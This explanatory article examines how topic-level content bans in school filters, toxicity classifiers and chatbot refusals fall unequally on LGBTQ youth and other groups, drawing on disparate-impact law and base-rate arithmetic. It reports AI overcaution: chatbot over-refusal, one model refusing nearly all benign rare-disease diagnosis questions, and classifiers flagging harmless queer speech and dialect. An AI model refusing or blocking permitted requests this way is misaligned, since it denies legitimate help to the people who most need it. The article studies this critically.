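# How Topic-Level Content Bans Affect the People the Topics Concern

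## What topic bans are and what disparate impact means

A topic-level ban is a rule that blocks, hides or refuses content because of its subject, regardless of its purpose or effect. For example, according to Refinery29's *When Internet Filters Think LGBTQ+ Websites Are Porn, Queer Kids Suffer*, filters on school and library computers sometimes label Everyone Is Gay, an advice site for young people, as pornography. The site's two founders answered questions from teenagers, such as whether it would be bad to come out to one's mother by email. A teenager who goes there for advice on coming out may get a block page instead. Kristin Russo, one of the founders, got one herself on a library computer in California. James LaRue of the American Library Association described the thinking of the people who set up such filters: "Oh this is gay stuff, that must be about sex".

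Cameron Samuels ran into a similar block as a ninth grader in Katy, Texas, while working on a class project. The school's filter blocked The Advocate, an LGBTQ news site, and The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for young LGBTQ people. American schools run these filters because the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of 2000 requires them to keep obscene or harmful images from students in order to get subsidized internet access. But The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) reports that Katy's filter also had a "human sexuality" category, which included information and support sites for LGBTQ people, and that the district had blocked the whole category.

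Outside schools, social media platforms hide posts about suicide or sexual violence, and developers train AI chatbots to refuse questions about these subjects. They are trying to prevent serious harms, but the people who live with a subject tend to raise it most, and a rule based only on subject treats trafficking survivors and traffickers the same way.

### Four devices

The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses, any one of which triggers a block. GoGuardian, a product that schools use to filter and monitor browsing, has a similar feature that alerts staff but leaves the page open. Maass, Barnett and Kelley's *GoGuardian*, a study for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that the feature had flagged a student for reading the Texas Driver Handbook, which warns that cocaine impairs concentration. Lists of addresses are usually sorted by subject.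 A filtering company assigns websites to categories, and the school district chooses which categories to block. One company, Blocksi, has 79 categories, including "abortion", "sex education" and "meaningless content", according to WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*.

A classifier is a model that gives each text a score. A toxicity classifier, for example, scores how rude, hateful or offensive a text is likely to seem. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and texts that score above it are flagged. GoGuardian sells software that sends a Smart Alert when it is at least 50% confident that a page is explicit. Maass and colleagues report that one alert went out after a student searched for "am i gay test" and opened a quiz. An error like this, in which a filter flags or blocks a harmless text or request, is called a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more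 explicit pages but also produces more false positives. No threshold prevents both false positives and missed explicit pages unless the scores perfectly separate explicit pages from other pages.

A restricted mode is a setting that hides a whole range of content from an account or a network. YouTube's Restricted Mode is the best-known example. A restricted mode normally uses a blocklist or a classifier, but the viewer's experience is different because the hidden items don't appear, and the viewer may never learn that they exist.

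The last device is a chatbot's refusal. Either the developer has trained the chatbot itself to decline, or a separate model, called a guardrail model, has labeled the input or output unsafe and stopped the exchange. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

These devices act at three points. Developers run blocklists and classifiers over web text before they train a model on it. Blocklists, classifiers and restricted modes also filter existing pages when a user searches for them or tries to view them. Refusals occur in the chatbot's reply. Where a device acts affects what anyone can later find out about the filtering. A school filter writes a log that a journalist can request. If a developer drops a page from the training data, users don't see a block, and the chatbot has slightly less information about the subject and the people who wrote on it.

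### Topic, intent and harm

A topic ban is one of at least three ways to write a rule. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend has been hoarding painkillers and talking about dying, and asks how many tablets would be dangerous.

Under a topic-based rule, the chatbot refuses to answer because the subject is overdose, regardless of who is asking or why. It may add a helpline number.

An intent-based rule judges a request by why the user appears to want the content. This user appears to want to protect a friend, so the chatbot gives the number of tablets. If the user made up the friend, the chatbot has told a suicidal person the dose.

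A harm-based rule decides what to withhold by how likely and how severe the harm from the content would be. Giving the number could lead to a death if the story is false, and someone worried about a friend doesn't need it. So the chatbot withholds the number but tells the user to move the tablets out of reach, ask the friend directly about suicide, and treat any overdose as an emergency even if the person feels well. An answer that gives the harmless help and withholds only the dangerous part is called a safe completion.

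Each alternative requires more of the software than a topic ban does. Another GoGuardian product, Beacon, is designed to identify the purpose of students' searches. It sorts them into phases that include "Help & Support", "Suicide Research" and "Active Planning", and notifies school staff. Most of the few dozen alerts that Maass and colleagues obtained followed plainly suicidal searches. But Beacon also reported a student as actively planning suicide after the student looked up a synonym for "Western Necktie" on a crossword site, where one answer was "noose". The sample is too small to give an error rate, but it gives some idea of how much software has to infer from a few typed words to apply an intent-based rule.

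### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the group they belong to. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention particular groups affects them unequally, whether or not anyone intended it.

Disparate impact entered American employment law with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before 1965, it let Black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments reserved for white workers. On July 2, 1965, the day the job-discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act (Title VII) took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to the high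 school diploma it already required. Neither requirement mentioned race, but 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case involving a set of tests that included these two, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose and allowed the requirements. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even when the employer has good intentions. An employer can keep such a practice by showing business necessity, meaning that the requirement is related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this because it had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted job performance, and employees who met neither requirement were doing their jobs satisfactorily.

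So a finding of unequal effect only begins the inquiry. For this first step, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the agency that enforces Title VII, uses a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The agency generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, its term for disparate impact. In *Griggs*, the ratio is 6/58, about 0.10, for the tests and 12/34, about 0.35, for the diploma. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers of people. Under the guidelines, when two procedures serve the employer's purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

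Title VII covers employment, not web filters, and the federal government is retreating from the doctrine even there. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing it. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its guidelines. The sequence of questions from *Griggs* is still a good way to think about filters. Does the ban fall harder on some group? If so, does it achieve its purpose? And would another rule achieve that purpose with a less unequal effect?

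The four-fifths rule itself carries over less well, because a filter that blocks a small share of requests can satisfy the rule and still be very unequal. Suppose a hypothetical filter allows 98% of harmless requests from most users and 90% of those from LGBTQ users. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.92, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but LGBTQ users are wrongly blocked five times as often (10% against 2%). Hiring tests reject many more people, so a large gap in rejection rates tends to show up in pass rates too.

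School filters offer examples of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In 2012 a federal court ordered the school district of Camdenton, Missouri, to stop using a filter that blocked supportive LGBTQ sites while leaving hostile ones open. The court ruled on the ground of viewpoint discrimination, but a filter category that singles out one group's websites is also close to disparate treatment. In Albuquerque, a school filter blocked a tenth grader's one-word search for "gay". Shellmarie Harris, the district's director of educational technology, told WIRED that the word alone should not have triggered a block. She guessed that the search was blocked because the results page listed local gay bars and the district blocks content about alcohol. If she is right, this is an example of disparate impact, because a rule about alcohol blocked a search about sexuality.

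Motives are hard to judge from outside. The 2011 Los Angeles Times editorial *ACLU's 'Don't Filter Me' campaign makes sense* allowed that some schools may have knowingly banned sites like The Trevor Project, while others believed they were blocking only pornography. New America's *How Anti-LGBTQ Web Filters Stand Between LGBTQ Youth and the Online Resources* says that many schools held that belief. Students see the same block page either way, which is a good reason to measure effects separately from motives.

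### The case for topic bans

Topic bans have persisted despite decades of complaints, for respectable reasons. They take little work to run. Harris points out that hundreds of thousands of websites appear every day and that her district cannot vet them. Topic bans are also predictable, because two people who ask for the same thing get the same result and the operator can state the rule in a sentence.

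They are hard to talk around as well. Once a rule takes account of purpose, people have a reason to invent purposes, and someone looking for a suicide method can say that it is for a novel. A topic ban ignores the novel. (It does not stop anyone from using another device, and three students in two districts told The Markup that they had turned to their phones.)

The argument for topic bans is strongest for products made for children. A nine-year-old has less use for frank material about sex or drugs than an adult has, and parents expect the school to have thought about it. The filtering company Securly defends its separate category for sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy sites on the grounds that it lets schools open those sites to the right age groups. The Rockwood district in Missouri opened The Trevor Project to high school students and kept it closed to younger ones. Age does not fully answer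 the objection to topic bans, however. Anne Russey, a therapist with two children in Katy's elementary schools, says that children start to work out whom they are attracted to in the upper elementary grades.

Then there is liability. Under CIPA the government can refuse internet subsidies to a district that fails to filter out pornography, but the law attaches no consequence to filtering too much. A little algebra shows what this does to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a page is pornographic, *b* the cost of letting a pornographic page through, and *a* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

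*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, that is, when *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. But the district bears *b*, while *a* falls mostly on students. From the district's point of view, *a* is close to zero, so the sensible threshold is too, and the district should block whenever it is in doubt. Rockwood's policy, as The Markup describes it, is to block first and unblock only for a compelling reason. That is rational for the district no matter how much it harms students.

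A lack of complaints is weak evidence that blocking does little harm, though officials sometimes cite it. The chief technology officer in Manatee County, Florida, said that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. But in 10 of the 16 districts whose records The Markup obtained, students had no way to appeal a block. LaRue also told Refinery29 that a closeted teenager who hits a block page is among the people least likely to call and complain.

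### Four links from a ban to a harm

Critics often say that topic bans suppress help-seeking. This is really four claims in a row:

1. The ban blocks benign content.
2. It blocks more of it for some groups than for others.
3. People in those groups then go without help.
4. They end up worse off.

Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. Rockwood's block on The Trevor Project for middle schoolers shows that benign content gets blocked in those schools, but not that LGBTQ students lose more than their classmates do. The same district's filter also kept a student from reading about *The Odyssey*, and comparing the two groups' losses would require rates for each.

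People who run into a block can sometimes find the information another way. Grace Steldt, who ran into Rockwood's filter while researching trans rights in eighth grade, did much of the work on her phone. Some people may even find a better source, such as a crisis line instead of the forum they were looking for. Others have no alternative. A student in LGBT Tech's *Student Voices* who could not safely come out at home said school "was really the only place I could actually do research safely", though the student was imagining what a block would do, not describing one that had happened. Russey fears that the district will "lose a student as a result of this filter". That fear is reasonable, but to test it, researchers would have to follow students over time or compare similar schools with and without the block.

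No single kind of study covers the whole chain. Calculations can show that unequal use of a subject leads to unequal blocking, given some assumptions, but they don't involve observing anyone. Tests of classifiers and audits of web text count the harmless passages that a filter flags and can compare passages by or about different groups, but they don't track people looking for help. Logs of filters in use record actual requests, but mostly not who made them. Experiments on chatbots are good at detecting unequal refusal because they can keep a request the same and change only the identity of the person asking, but they stop at the chatbot's reply. To learn what people did next, researchers mostly have to rely on surveys and interviews, where the answers depend on memory and on who agreed to take part.

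## Why a rule that treats everyone alike can burden some groups more

A group's burden is the share of all its requests that are benign and blocked. To add to the burden, a request has to touch the banned topic, be benign, and run into a block anyway. So the burden is the product of three shares:

burden = *t* × *g* × *f*

Here *t* is the share of the group's requests that touch the topic, *g* is the share of those topic requests that are benign, and *f* is the share of the benign topic requests that the filter blocks. (The formula ignores requests that a filter mistakes for the topic, such as a crossword clue about neckties.)

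The first term depends on people's lives. The second depends on what they want the content for and what the operator counts as harmful. The operator has the most direct control over the third. If a topic-level ban worked perfectly, *f* would be 100%, since the rule makes no exception for benign requests. Actual filters miss some requests on the topic because people misspell words or use euphemisms, so *f* is usually lower.

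Suppose Group A raises a topic in 20% of its requests, everyone else raises it in 1%, and the other two terms are the same for both.

| | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that touch the topic (*t*) | 20% | 1% |
| Topic requests that are benign (*g*) | 99% | 99% |
| Benign topic requests that the filter blocks (*f*) | 30% | 30% |
| Burden | 5.94% | 0.297% |

Group A's burden is 20 times as large, even though the filter makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups. Someone who makes 100 requests a month would be wrongly blocked about six times a month in Group A and about once every three months outside it.

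An overall average hides this difference between groups. If Group A makes up 5% of users and everyone makes the same number of requests, the average burden is 0.58%. An operator could truthfully report that figure even though Group A gets just over half of the wrongful blocks.

### How unequal the first term is

The 20-fold gap is made up, but surveys give a rough idea of real gaps. In *Accessing sexual health information online*, Mitchell, Ybarra and colleagues surveyed 5,542 American internet users aged 13 to 18 in 2010 and 2011. In the year before the survey, 78% of gay, lesbian and queer respondents had looked up sexual health information online, compared with 19% of heterosexual respondents. For depression, suicide or anxiety, the figures were 43% and 10%.

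Both ratios are about four, but they compare numbers of people, and the formula uses the ratio of requests. If 19% of one group has searched at all, the ratio of people cannot exceed about five, however often the other group searches. The ratio of requests could be well above that, or below four if the few heterosexual teenagers who searched did so a lot. The sample is also a little skewed, because 1,203 of the 1,282 gay, lesbian and queer respondents came through GLSEN, an LGBTQ education group, and people on its mailing list may be more interested in the subject than most. The researchers weighted the data, but this corrects only for differences they measured.

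The gaps between groups are smaller for broader topics. Hopelab (2024) found that 91% of LGBTQ+ young people look for behavioral health information online, compared with 61% of their peers. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales and found that 38% of victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of those with no experience of such violence.

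Some groups are also more likely to avoid the product altogether. The Rithm Project's *It's there when people aren't* describes a survey of 2,400 young people in which 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents chose on principle not to use AI, compared with 13.5% of the others. People who don't use the product can't be wrongly blocked, so a group's total number of wrongful blocks can be lower than its burden suggests.

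### When the error rate differs too

Because the terms multiply, the gaps between groups multiply too. If the filter blocks 45% of Group A's benign requests on the topic and 30% of everyone else's, the error rates differ by a factor of 1.5, but the burdens differ by a factor of 30 (8.91% against 0.297%).

Error rates can vary a lot within what looks like a single subject. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's model eight sets of medical questions. It refused 8.0% of one set and 99.4% of another, which asked for diagnoses of rare diseases. Refusals were nearly universal for inherited metabolic disorders in children, but not for autoimmune diseases in adults. These were test questions, but if the pattern holds for real requests, the parents of a child with such a disorder would have a much higher *f* than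 an adult with lupus.

An audit can easily miss most of the gap. An auditor who tests the filter only on benign requests about the topic will find the factor of 1.5, while one who samples from all requests will find the factor of 30. Both might call their result a false positive rate.

The gap grows further if people are penalized only after several blocks. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, works through a case with two neighborhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. A surveillance system checks everyone against 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches three or more. The chance of an accidental match on each indicator is 0.5% in one neighborhood and 2% in the other, which the authorities watch more closely. That fourfold difference produces about 1,400 false alerts in the first and 32,300 in the second, 23 times as many.

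The same thing would happen on a service that suspended accounts after three blocks in a month. If each person made 100 requests a month and blocks fell independently at the rates in the table, wrongful blocks alone would get about 94% of Group A suspended, compared with 0.3% of everyone else. Pollanen concludes that only equal surveillance would produce equal outcomes. That remedy isn't available for filters, because the unequal exposure comes from what people need to ask about.

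### Most blocked requests are benign

In the example, 9,900 of every 10,000 requests about the topic are benign, whichever group they come from. The filter blocks 30% of these, or 2,970. If it also catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, it blocks 3,060 requests in all, and 97% of them are benign.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. If *c* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, the probability that a blocked request is benign is

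*g* × *f* / (*g* × *f* + (1 − *g*) × *c*) = 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.009) ≈ 0.97.

The filter is three times as likely to block a harmful request as a benign one, but there are 99 times as many benign ones.

Real systems run into the same problem. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had AI models check a random set of posts, of which human annotators had flagged only 2.4%. In one setup, Llama 4 flagged 49.2% and Gemma 3 flagged 55.1%. Even if those two models caught every post that the humans had flagged, about 95% of their flags were wrong by the humans' standard. (Gemini 3.5 did much better and flagged under 6%.)

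A more accurate filter doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, about 96% of the messages it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

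The share of false alarms can be much lower than the 97% in the example. Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle, a company that monitors students' school accounts, sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

When misuse is rare, a higher rate of misuse can't explain much of why one group gets more blocks than another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that a filter with the same error rates for everyone flags a share *f* + *h* × (*c* − *f*) of a group's topic requests, where *h* is the share of those requests that are harmful, *f* is the share of harmless requests the filter flags, and *c* is the share of harmful requests it flags. With *f* at 30% and *c* at 90%, if misuse were ten times as common in Group A (10% against 1%), the filter would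 flag 36% of its topic requests instead of 30.6%.

### When a ban is worth its cost

A filter that is wrong 97% of the time can still be worth having, if misuse is bad enough. Let *V* be the loss averted by preventing one misuse and *L* the loss from one wrongful block. In the example, the filter prevents 90 misuses at the price of 2,970 wrongful blocks, so it does more good than harm if 90 × *V* > 2,970 × *L*, or *V* > 33 × *L*. In general, the condition is

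*V* / *L* > (*g* / (1 − *g*)) × (*f* / *c*).

The first factor is the number of benign requests for each harmful one (99 here). The second is the ratio of the rates at which the filter blocks the two kinds (one third here). The share of requests that touch the topic, *t*, no longer appears. The two groups differ only in *t*, so a cost-benefit calculation on the totals can favor a ban without showing who bears the burden.

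The answer depends heavily on the topic. If only 10% of requests were benign, the ban would do more good than harm as long as each misuse it prevented averted more than 1/27 of the loss caused by a wrongful block, and few people would object to it.

Catastrophic misuse can justify a ban even when almost everyone's purpose is benign. Suppose one request in a million is harmful. The ban then breaks even if one misuse does as much harm as about 333,000 wrongful blocks. If each wrongful block wastes an hour of someone's time, that adds up to 38 years, roughly what a person loses by dying in middle age. So a ban that reliably prevented one death per misuse would about break even, and one that prevented an attack with thousands of victims would prevent many times more harm than it caused.

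Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's chatbot should behave, recommends a similar exercise, in which Claude imagines 1,000 users sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because those people could do little damage or because the rest benefit a lot.

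According to the document, Claude should also consider whether the information is freely available. *V* should therefore include only the harm that a block prevents. If three out of four blocked misusers find what they want elsewhere, the break-even ratio in the original example rises from 33 to 132. Benign users can look elsewhere too, which lowers *L*.

A ban that passes the break-even test is better than no rule, but a narrower filter may be better still. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change to filters that hand biology questions to a less capable model. The change cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, and the company expected fewer handovers of everyday questions about lab results and symptoms. If a filter like the one in the example cut its wrongful blocks by 85% and still caught 90% of misuse, its break-even ratio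 would fall from 33 to about 5.

### Who gains, and how much a block costs

Bans also protect people, sometimes the same people they burden. A survey by GLSEN (2013) found that 42% of LGBT youth had been bullied or harassed online, compared with 15% of other young people. A ban on hate speech against LGBT youth could do them more good than harm, even if it also blocked many of their own posts.

Suppose Group A makes up 5% of users in the example and receives about 1,520 of the 2,970 wrongful blocks. If misuse hurts people at random, Group A gets only 5% of the protection, and the ban benefits its members on balance only if *V* is at least about 340 times *L*. If all the misuse is aimed at Group A, a ratio of 17 is enough. At the harassment rates GLSEN found, the group would make up about 13% of the victims, and the ratio would have to be at least about 130. A ban with a large net benefit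 for users as a whole can therefore leave Group A worse off.

Blocks also differ in how much harm they do. Among the teenagers in Mitchell and colleagues' survey who had looked up sexual health information, 27% of gay, lesbian and queer respondents did so because they had no one to ask, compared with 10% of heterosexual respondents. If a block harms someone with no one to ask ten times as much as it harms anyone else, the average harm per block would be 1.8 times as high for the gay, lesbian and queer respondents. A 20-fold gap in burdens would then become a 36-fold gap in harm.

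The factor of ten is a guess. The Trevor Project's *Online Experiences and Mental Health of LGBTQ Young People* found that LGBTQ young people with an online space where they felt safe and understood were less likely to have considered or attempted suicide in the past year. This suggests that some blocks could do great harm. But the study found only an association, and young people who had considered or attempted suicide were also more likely to go online because they had trouble finding connection elsewhere.

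### Equal error rates or equal burdens

An operator who wants to treat groups equally has to choose between equalizing error rates and equalizing burdens. The filter in the example already has equal error rates, because *f* is the same for everyone. Equalizing burdens means making *t* × *g* × *f* the same for everyone, which would mean cutting *f* for Group A from 30% to 1.5%. Blocking more requests from everyone else would not equalize the burdens, because even if the filter blocked every topic request from outside Group A, the burden there would reach only 0.99%.

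Cutting *f* for one group is disparate treatment, because two people who typed the same words would get different results depending on who they were. The operator would also have to know who belongs to Group A, which a closeted teenager has good reason not to reveal. Misusers would have an incentive to claim membership.

Equal error rates can still burden one group more when the groups differ in *g*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains a result that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Unless a classifier is perfect, two groups with different shares of harmful requests cannot have the same false positive rate, the same rate of missed harms and the same probability that a flag is correct all at once. Suppose 99.9% of Group A's requests on the topic are benign, as might be true of trafficking survivors who ask about trafficking, compared with 99% of everyone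 else's. With identical error rates, a blocked request from Group A has a 0.3% chance of being harmful, against 2.9% for the others. The break-even ratio is 333 for Group A's requests and 33 for the others.

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Long imagines a grader whose Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections of a course. In the first section, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The grader wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A students in the first section (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in the second (40%). Long thinks a student wrongly given a B in the second section can complain about the mistake, but not that the grading was unfair to the section. In Long's view, a different threshold for some group would be justified if errors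 harmed its members more.

That is a good argument against equalizing error rates or burdens for their own sake. Red lights delay taxi drivers more than other people, and hardly anyone considers them unfair for it. But that judgment assumes that the lights prevent enough crashes to justify the delay, and that no equally safe alternative would cause less of it. These are the last two questions from *Griggs*, and a large gap in burdens is a reason to ask them.

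The right goal also depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a test leads to a second look, and that equal false positive rates may matter most when the decision is whether to detain someone. An alert that a counselor reviews is more like the test, while a block page with no appeal is closer to detention, though much less serious, because a mistaken block harms the person directly.

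An operator can avoid much of the dilemma by lowering *f* for everyone. If *f* fell from 30% to 3%, the burdens would fall to 0.594% and 0.0297%. This would eliminate nine out of ten wrongful blocks and shrink the gap between the groups from 5.6 percentage points to 0.56. The ratio would still be 20, so an audit that reported only the ratio would show no improvement.

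## Controlled tests of toxicity classifiers

Most of the calculations above assumed that a filter has the same error rate for everyone. Researchers can test whether real filters do by running texts they choose through them. Much of this work concerns toxicity classifiers, which are not meant to single out any subject. But a classifier becomes a topic ban in practice if naming a group is enough to push a text over its threshold.

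The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

### How a classifier learns that "gay" is toxic

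Jigsaw's researchers noticed that their early models gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Some identity terms were much more common in the toxic comments than in the rest.

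| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

About 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If a word is six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, a comment containing it has about a 58% chance of being toxic (6 × 9.6%). This is close to the direct count in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), which found that raters had labeled 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" as toxic.

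So the word was a good clue in this data. Training adjusts a model to bring its scores closer to the raters' labels, and raising the score of anything that contains "gay" gets most of those 868 comments right. To do better, the model has to learn which surrounding words separate an insult from a plain statement. It can learn this only from harmless comments that contain the word, and there were only about 370 of them. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so short harmless comments with the word were probably even rarer.

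Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences and inserted about 50 identity terms into each. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others were hostile, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Two sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in their scores must come from the term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers labeling "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

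To fix the problem, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms, making the training data less than 4% larger. They added enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples down to the average for texts of similar length. They assumed that encyclopedia text is not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead.

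They then took the difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, so most of the unevenness remained. In the control, the total rose slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement came from the passages' content, not the extra data. The models remained about as good at telling toxic Wikipedia comments from harmless ones. The chance that a random toxic comment outscored a random harmless one was 96.0% before and 95.9% after. The total is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier flags anyone.

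Jigsaw used the same technique in later versions of Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared the first version with the sixth and found that the bias against words like "gay" and "homosexual" had shrunk but not disappeared.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Dixon and colleagues' models were small neural networks trained on a single set of comments. A large language model's training text includes many harmless sentences about gay people, so this particular mistake should be rarer today, although extra examples can't fix every problem.

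### Texts by a group

Dixon and colleagues' templates mention groups, but a text that mentions gay people could be written by anyone, and most of what gay people write is about other subjects. Researchers need texts written by a group's members to learn whether a classifier treats their writing differently.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested classifiers trained on five collections of labeled tweets. With all five, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English or came from people who identified themselves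 as African American.

A higher flag rate does not necessarily mean a higher false positive rate, because the tweets were not matched pairs and one set could have contained more real insults. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by showing annotators the same tweets with or without a note about the dialect. Annotators who saw the note were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels were wrong. Dixon and colleagues' fix would not correct those labels, because it only changes how often a word appears in harmless text.

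*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. The researchers connect this to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people trade as a way of coping with hostility. When they read the tweets, they found that Perspective had failed to recognize when a conventionally offensive word had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

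Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness, and a white nationalist can be polite, so Perspective could have ranked some of these accounts correctly by that definition. The ranking would still be a bad guide to which accounts to remove.

A defender of Perspective could also reply that the study measured scores, and a high score by itself doesn't take down a tweet. Dixon and colleagues similarly distinguish a biased model from an unfair use of it. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a model that overrates the toxicity of "gay" makes it harder to talk there about anything involving the word. If moderators review every comment before publication, highest scores first, comments containing the word may appear sooner, and people who wrote about something else have to wait. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in a batch, the bias may not affect anyone.

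Tests of scores show what would happen at a given threshold, but not which thresholds operators use. Researchers often use 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized its scores on a set of texts that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean about a 21% chance on a forum where only 10% of comments are toxic. Most of the comments the forum deleted at that score would be harmless.

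### Gaps that outsiders can measure but not explain

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, and that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They report that it disproportionately flags LGBTQ content, reclaimed slurs and African American English, while missing hate against marginalized groups. A group can therefore lose more of its own posts to the filter and get less protection from it. The errors also vary by language. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

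The survey calls such disparities "measurable but not explicable". Anyone with access could submit texts and compare the scores, but Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, where the training texts came from or how the labeling worked. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of a dialect, the cause could be the choice of annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Each cause would need a different fix. Hiring new annotators won't help much if the instructions are at fault, nor will rewriting the instructions help if the training data contains hardly any harmless text in the dialect.

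Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving researchers a way to use earlier versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic and only 232 changed from nontoxic to toxic. The drag queens' scores might also have changed. Nobody will be able to check after December, although Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

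Their paper argues that researchers should own the tools they measure with, so it has a reason to emphasize Perspective's failures. But it also credits Jigsaw for publishing the "I am a gay man" failure, which few companies would have done. Perspective's competitors have attracted less criticism partly because outsiders know less about them.

### Reclaimed slurs and Perspective's successors

Many websites are replacing tools like Perspective with language models that apply a written policy. These models have a much better chance of understanding context. A hard test of this is reclaimed slurs, which began as insults but which members of the targeted group now use among themselves with affection or pride. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research by Rebecca Dorn and Lee Kezar, who found that language models routinely mislabeled the speech of queer and non-binary people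 as harmful, particularly when it contained reclaimed slurs.

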